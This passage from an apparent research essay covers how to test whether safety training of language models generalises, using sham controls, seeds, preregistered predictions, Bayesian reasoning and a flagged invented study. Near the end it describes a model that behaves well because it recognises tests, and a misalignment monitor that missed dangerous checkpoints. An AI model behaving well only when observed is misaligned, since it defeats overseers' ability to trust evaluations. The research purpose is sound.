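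The closest real case is an experiment in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on code, German summaries and science questions, one after the other. They trained some copies on these tasks alone. For others, they added either training on 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers, or training to match the original model's output scores on those 500 examples. They then measured how far the refusal direction had rotated, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

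| Training | Similarity to original refusal direction | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and refusal examples | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and matching the original | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |

Training with refusal examples rotated the direction by a little over 40 degrees. Training on the tasks alone rotated it almost as far and made the model less safe, so the amount of rotation is not evidence of safety here. Without this control, the rotation would have looked like a deep change in how the model represents refusal. The direction may have rotated differently in the two copies, but comparing each copy with the original cannot show this.

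Training on tasks alone is an imperfect sham control, because code and summaries look nothing like refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used another control, training a small Llama model on its own answers to ordinary questions so that it had almost nothing new to learn. It ended up much less harmful than copies trained on answers written by people, which suggests that the new content or style caused most of the damage, rather than the weight updates themselves.

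Their experiments also show why one model of each kind is not enough. Each training run was repeated with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73 to 82 per cent after training that differed only in the seed, partly because of the seed and partly because the model's answers were random. A researcher who compared one safety-trained model with one sham-trained model could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the safety training.

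Answer length can mislead too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice until it misbehaved on other subjects, then trained it on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after 40 examples and to resist further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Other researchers had linked misalignment to a sudden turn in the weights, but this also failed to track the model's behaviour through repeated rounds of training.

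### Matching each control to a rival explanation

Each control tests a specific alternative to the claim that safety training gave the model a representation that will keep it safe on new inputs.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The method finds structure in any network | Randomised networks | The real network scores clearly higher |
| Any training moves activations | Sham fine-tuning | The change appears only after safety training |
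| The shift reflects refusal style or length | Matched responses, including stock refusals of harmless requests | The change remains when the answers look the same |
| The picture depends on the prompts | Axes fixed in advance, held-out prompts and more components | New prompts separate along the same axes |
| The result is due to chance | Several seeds and permuted labels | The result recurs across seeds and vanishes when the labels are shuffled |
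| The model does not use the feature | Causal test on out-of-distribution inputs | Changing the feature changes refusals there |
| The change is shallow | Further training, such as a relearning test | The feature and the behaviour both survive |

No single control covers the whole list. A sham-trained copy, for instance, could not have shown how much each model relied on its refusal direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by also removing each model's own refusal direction. In Llama-3-8B, this eliminated 71 per cent of refusals in the copies trained to match the original, but only 6 per cent in those trained on refusal examples. The second group refused nearly every harmful request, so they must have relied largely on something other than that direction at the chosen layer.

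### An invented study of refusal training

The following study applies most of these controls to the running example. The study and its numbers are invented.

A developer wants to know whether refusal training in English chat will make a model refuse harmful steps as an agent. The developer starts with five small base models that differ only in the random seed of their initial training, and makes three trained copies of each. With the base models, this gives 20 models in four groups of five. Every trained copy sees 4,000 chats and learns to refuse half of them in the same few words. The groups differ in which requests they refuse:

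- **Safety-trained** models refuse harmful requests in varied wording and answer harmless ones.
- **Sham-trained** models never see a harmful request. They refuse harmless questions about gardening and answer everything else.
- **Narrow** models refuse every request that begins "Tell me exactly how to", whether or not it is harmful, and answer harmless requests that begin in other ways.

The narrow models are cases where generalisation should fail. They never learn to give harmful answers, because that could cause emergent misalignment and make them unsafe for a different reason. On a chat test where every harmful request begins with the stock phrase, they refuse about as often as the safety-trained models.

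A second team tests the models under code names, using only chat prompts and without knowing how each model was trained. For each harmful request, the team writes a harmless one with the same structure and opening words. It uses half of these pairs to find a harm direction. On the other half, it replaces the model's activation along that direction with the activation from the harmless partner. The model's score is the share of harmful requests that it normally refuses but answers after the swap. The score should be high if the model refuses because requests are harmful. If it refuses because of the opening words, the swap should make little difference, since both requests share them. The base and sham-trained models should score near zero because they refuse few requests to begin with. The team also swaps activations along random directions to measure how many refusals disappear regardless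 of the direction chosen.

The team records its predictions before anyone runs an agent task. It predicts that a model that scores at least 50 per cent will carry out harmful steps in at most 10 per cent of 500 agent tasks, and that a model that scores less will do so in at least 40 per cent. A rate between 10 and 40 per cent counts as a failed prediction. Models in the first group must also complete at least 90 per cent of harmless tasks, since a model that refused everything would otherwise pass.

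The developer runs the agent tasks and compares the results with the record, then repeats the swap on those tasks to see whether the harm reading affects refusals there too. Finally, the developer trains every model on ordinary coding tasks and repeats all the measurements.

The possible results have different implications for the training and for the measurement:

| Result on the agent tasks | What follows |
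|---|---|
| Safety-trained models score high and refuse; the others score low and comply | Supports both the generalisation claim and the use of the score to predict it |
| Safety-trained models score high but comply | Refutes both |
| Safety-trained and narrow models all score high, but only the safety-trained ones refuse | The training generalised, but the score did not predict it |
| Safety-trained models score low but refuse | The training generalised for a reason the score missed |
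| Sham-trained models refuse harmful steps as often as safety-trained ones | The safety content was not what made the difference |
| Safety-trained models refuse, but the swap has no effect in agent work | The score may be a useful marker, but the explanation behind it is unproven |

With only five seeds, even the best result would be modest evidence. Each base model has one safety-trained copy and one narrow copy. If exactly one copy in each pair refuses as an agent, someone guessing at random would pick the right one in all five pairs about 3 per cent of the time. They would get at least four right 19 per cent of the time, so a result with a single mistake would be hard to distinguish from luck.

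The narrow models may also be too easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for more broadly trained ones. Detecting differences among the five safety-trained models would be a fairer test because nobody planted those differences, though five models are too few to support strong conclusions.

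### Recording predictions

Several recent studies of language models have recorded their predictions in this way. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, fixed the data, the layers and six predictions, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing any result on held-out data. The researchers committed these to version control, which keeps a history of every change.

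*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score because the instrument or the intervention did not work properly. The last category stops researchers from counting a broken experiment as a success, or from excusing a failure afterwards. The researchers also trained models with three more seeds and left those models unexamined for a later replication.

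*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends going further and testing the prediction on a model that has not yet been released. Researchers name the eligible model families in advance and set a rule for choosing among new releases, so nobody can adjust the analysis to suit the model. A safety team could do the same by finalising its internals-based score on current models and then predicting how the next release will behave.

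### How much each kind of evidence should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows what the controls gain. Let G be the claim that a model's safe behaviour generalises, and E the evidence. Then

P(G given E) = P(E given G) × P(G) / [P(E given G) × P(G) + P(E given not G) × P(not G)].

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose the developer initially thinks G is 50 per cent likely to be true. PCA plots show two separate clusters for 95 per cent of models that generalise and 80 per cent of models that do not. A prediction of success is recorded for 80 per cent of models that generalise and 20 per cent of those that do not.

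| Evidence | Rate if G is true | Rate if G is false | Belief in G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot shows clusters | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Plot shows no clusters | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded prediction of success | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Recorded prediction of failure | 20% | 80% | 20% |

When training generalises, clusters appear in the plot more often than the prediction succeeds, but they hardly change the developer's belief because they appear almost as often when generalisation fails. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of a result's rate when training generalises to its rate when it doesn't, which is about 1.2 for the clusters and 4 for the prediction. It would take about eight independent plots showing clusters to equal one successful prediction, and plots of neighbouring layers in the same model are far from independent. With these figures, the plot is more informative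 when the clusters are missing than when they appear.

Recording the prediction matters because researchers who can choose a measurement after seeing the results are more likely to report a favourable one when the claim is false. Suppose a researcher has ten independent measurements, each as reliable as the one used in the recorded prediction, and reports whichever looks best. At least one will look favourable for 89 per cent of models that do not generalise, and for practically all models that do. The report should then raise the developer's confidence that the model generalises from 50 to only 53 per cent. A reader who did not know about the other nine measurements would think it should rise to 80 per cent.

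### Cost and the shortage of known cases

*Dead Salmons* points out that shuffling labels or randomising part of a network needs no retraining, and that researchers can often reuse activations they have already recorded. Controls that require new training take more computing time. Each autoencoder in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one GPU, which most laboratories could manage. Fraser and colleagues produced 150 saved models for a study they describe as preliminary. At that scale, the 15 training runs of the invented study would be routine. A frontier developer could not realistically repeat its entire safety training 15 times, but it might run sham versions of the last stage, or test the method on smaller models and argue that the result carries over.

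A bigger difficulty is estimating the rates in the Bayesian calculation, which requires many models whose generalisation researchers already know. Suppose they had ten models that generalised and ten that did not, and the prediction was favourable for eight of the first group and two of the second. The true rates of favourable predictions could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent in the first group and from 3 to 56 per cent in the second. This result would be fair evidence that the prediction carries some information, but would leave its strength very uncertain. The 270 bracket-matching models were enough to study this kind of prediction, but only for a very simple task.

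*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that would supply more cases for mathematical reasoning. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as different numbers, and must predict whether the model will still be right on the changed versions. The final test uses 30 problems that the organisers keep private. Pairing problems with at least eight models gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases.

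This design makes good use of a few models, but 240 cases from eight models give only eight examples of how a model can generalise. Every type of model in the private test also appears in the public validation data, so the competition tests predictions about new problems more than predictions about new models, which are what a developer needs after training one.

### If behaviour needs testing anyway

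A sceptic can object that the invented study ends with a behavioural test. If the developer has to run the agent tasks to check the internal score, the score seems unnecessary.

For inputs that the developer can test, this is largely correct, and the internal score should at least have to improve on behavioural evidence that is easy to collect. In the invented study, a few harmful chat requests without the stock phrase would probably expose the narrow models without anyone examining activations. Early results from the mathematics competition also support this. In a trial on one model, a probe predicted robustness with 58 per cent accuracy, while signals of the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The estimates were too uncertain to show that the confidence signals are better, but they give no sign that the probe is better.

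*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers a good way to measure what a new method adds. It considers a practitioner who has five ordinary ways of training a probe and uses validation data to choose the best one for each task. It then adds probes built on sparse autoencoders to the options. Across 113 datasets under normal conditions, the practitioner would have chosen the new method 14 times, and average performance on the final test fell slightly. When the test inputs differed from the training inputs, in language for example, the autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. A safety team could likewise predict agent behaviour from every behavioural test it has, then add the internal score and check whether its predictions for new models improve.

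The strongest argument for internal evidence is that it might help with inputs that nobody can test properly. A developer cannot safely give a model control of a real power grid to see whether it will cause a blackout, and the model may detect that a simulated grid is a test. If an internal score had correctly predicted behaviour across many testable distribution shifts, it might also provide some evidence about these cases.

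That step needs its own argument, because the developer would have calibrated the score only on shifts that were possible to test. A model that behaves well because it recognises tests could get a reassuring score and behave well in every calibration experiment. The score might then fail to predict its behaviour in real use, which is the case the developer wanted to know about.

Developers can gather some evidence on how far the link between a score and behaviour extends by leaving whole kinds of shift out of calibration. They could calibrate the score on new topics and languages, then use it to predict behaviour with tools. Next they could calibrate on all three and predict behaviour in long simulated tasks with higher stakes. If accuracy fell as the inputs became less familiar, developers would have little reason to trust the score on even less familiar ones. A result from Nghiem and colleagues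 supports caution. Their monitor for emergent misalignment missed most of the dangerous checkpoints when they left both the extreme-sports data and the harmful advice out of calibration.

If swapping the harm reading changed refusals in every setting the developer could test, this causal evidence would give the developer a stronger reason than correlation alone to expect the link to hold in an untested setting. The developer would still have to argue that the model will recognise harm there and that nothing will outweigh the signal to refuse. Rodríguez and colleagues found that asking models to act through tools was enough to raise the harm reading they needed before they refused. Nobody knows how much more it would rise if a model controlled a real power grid.
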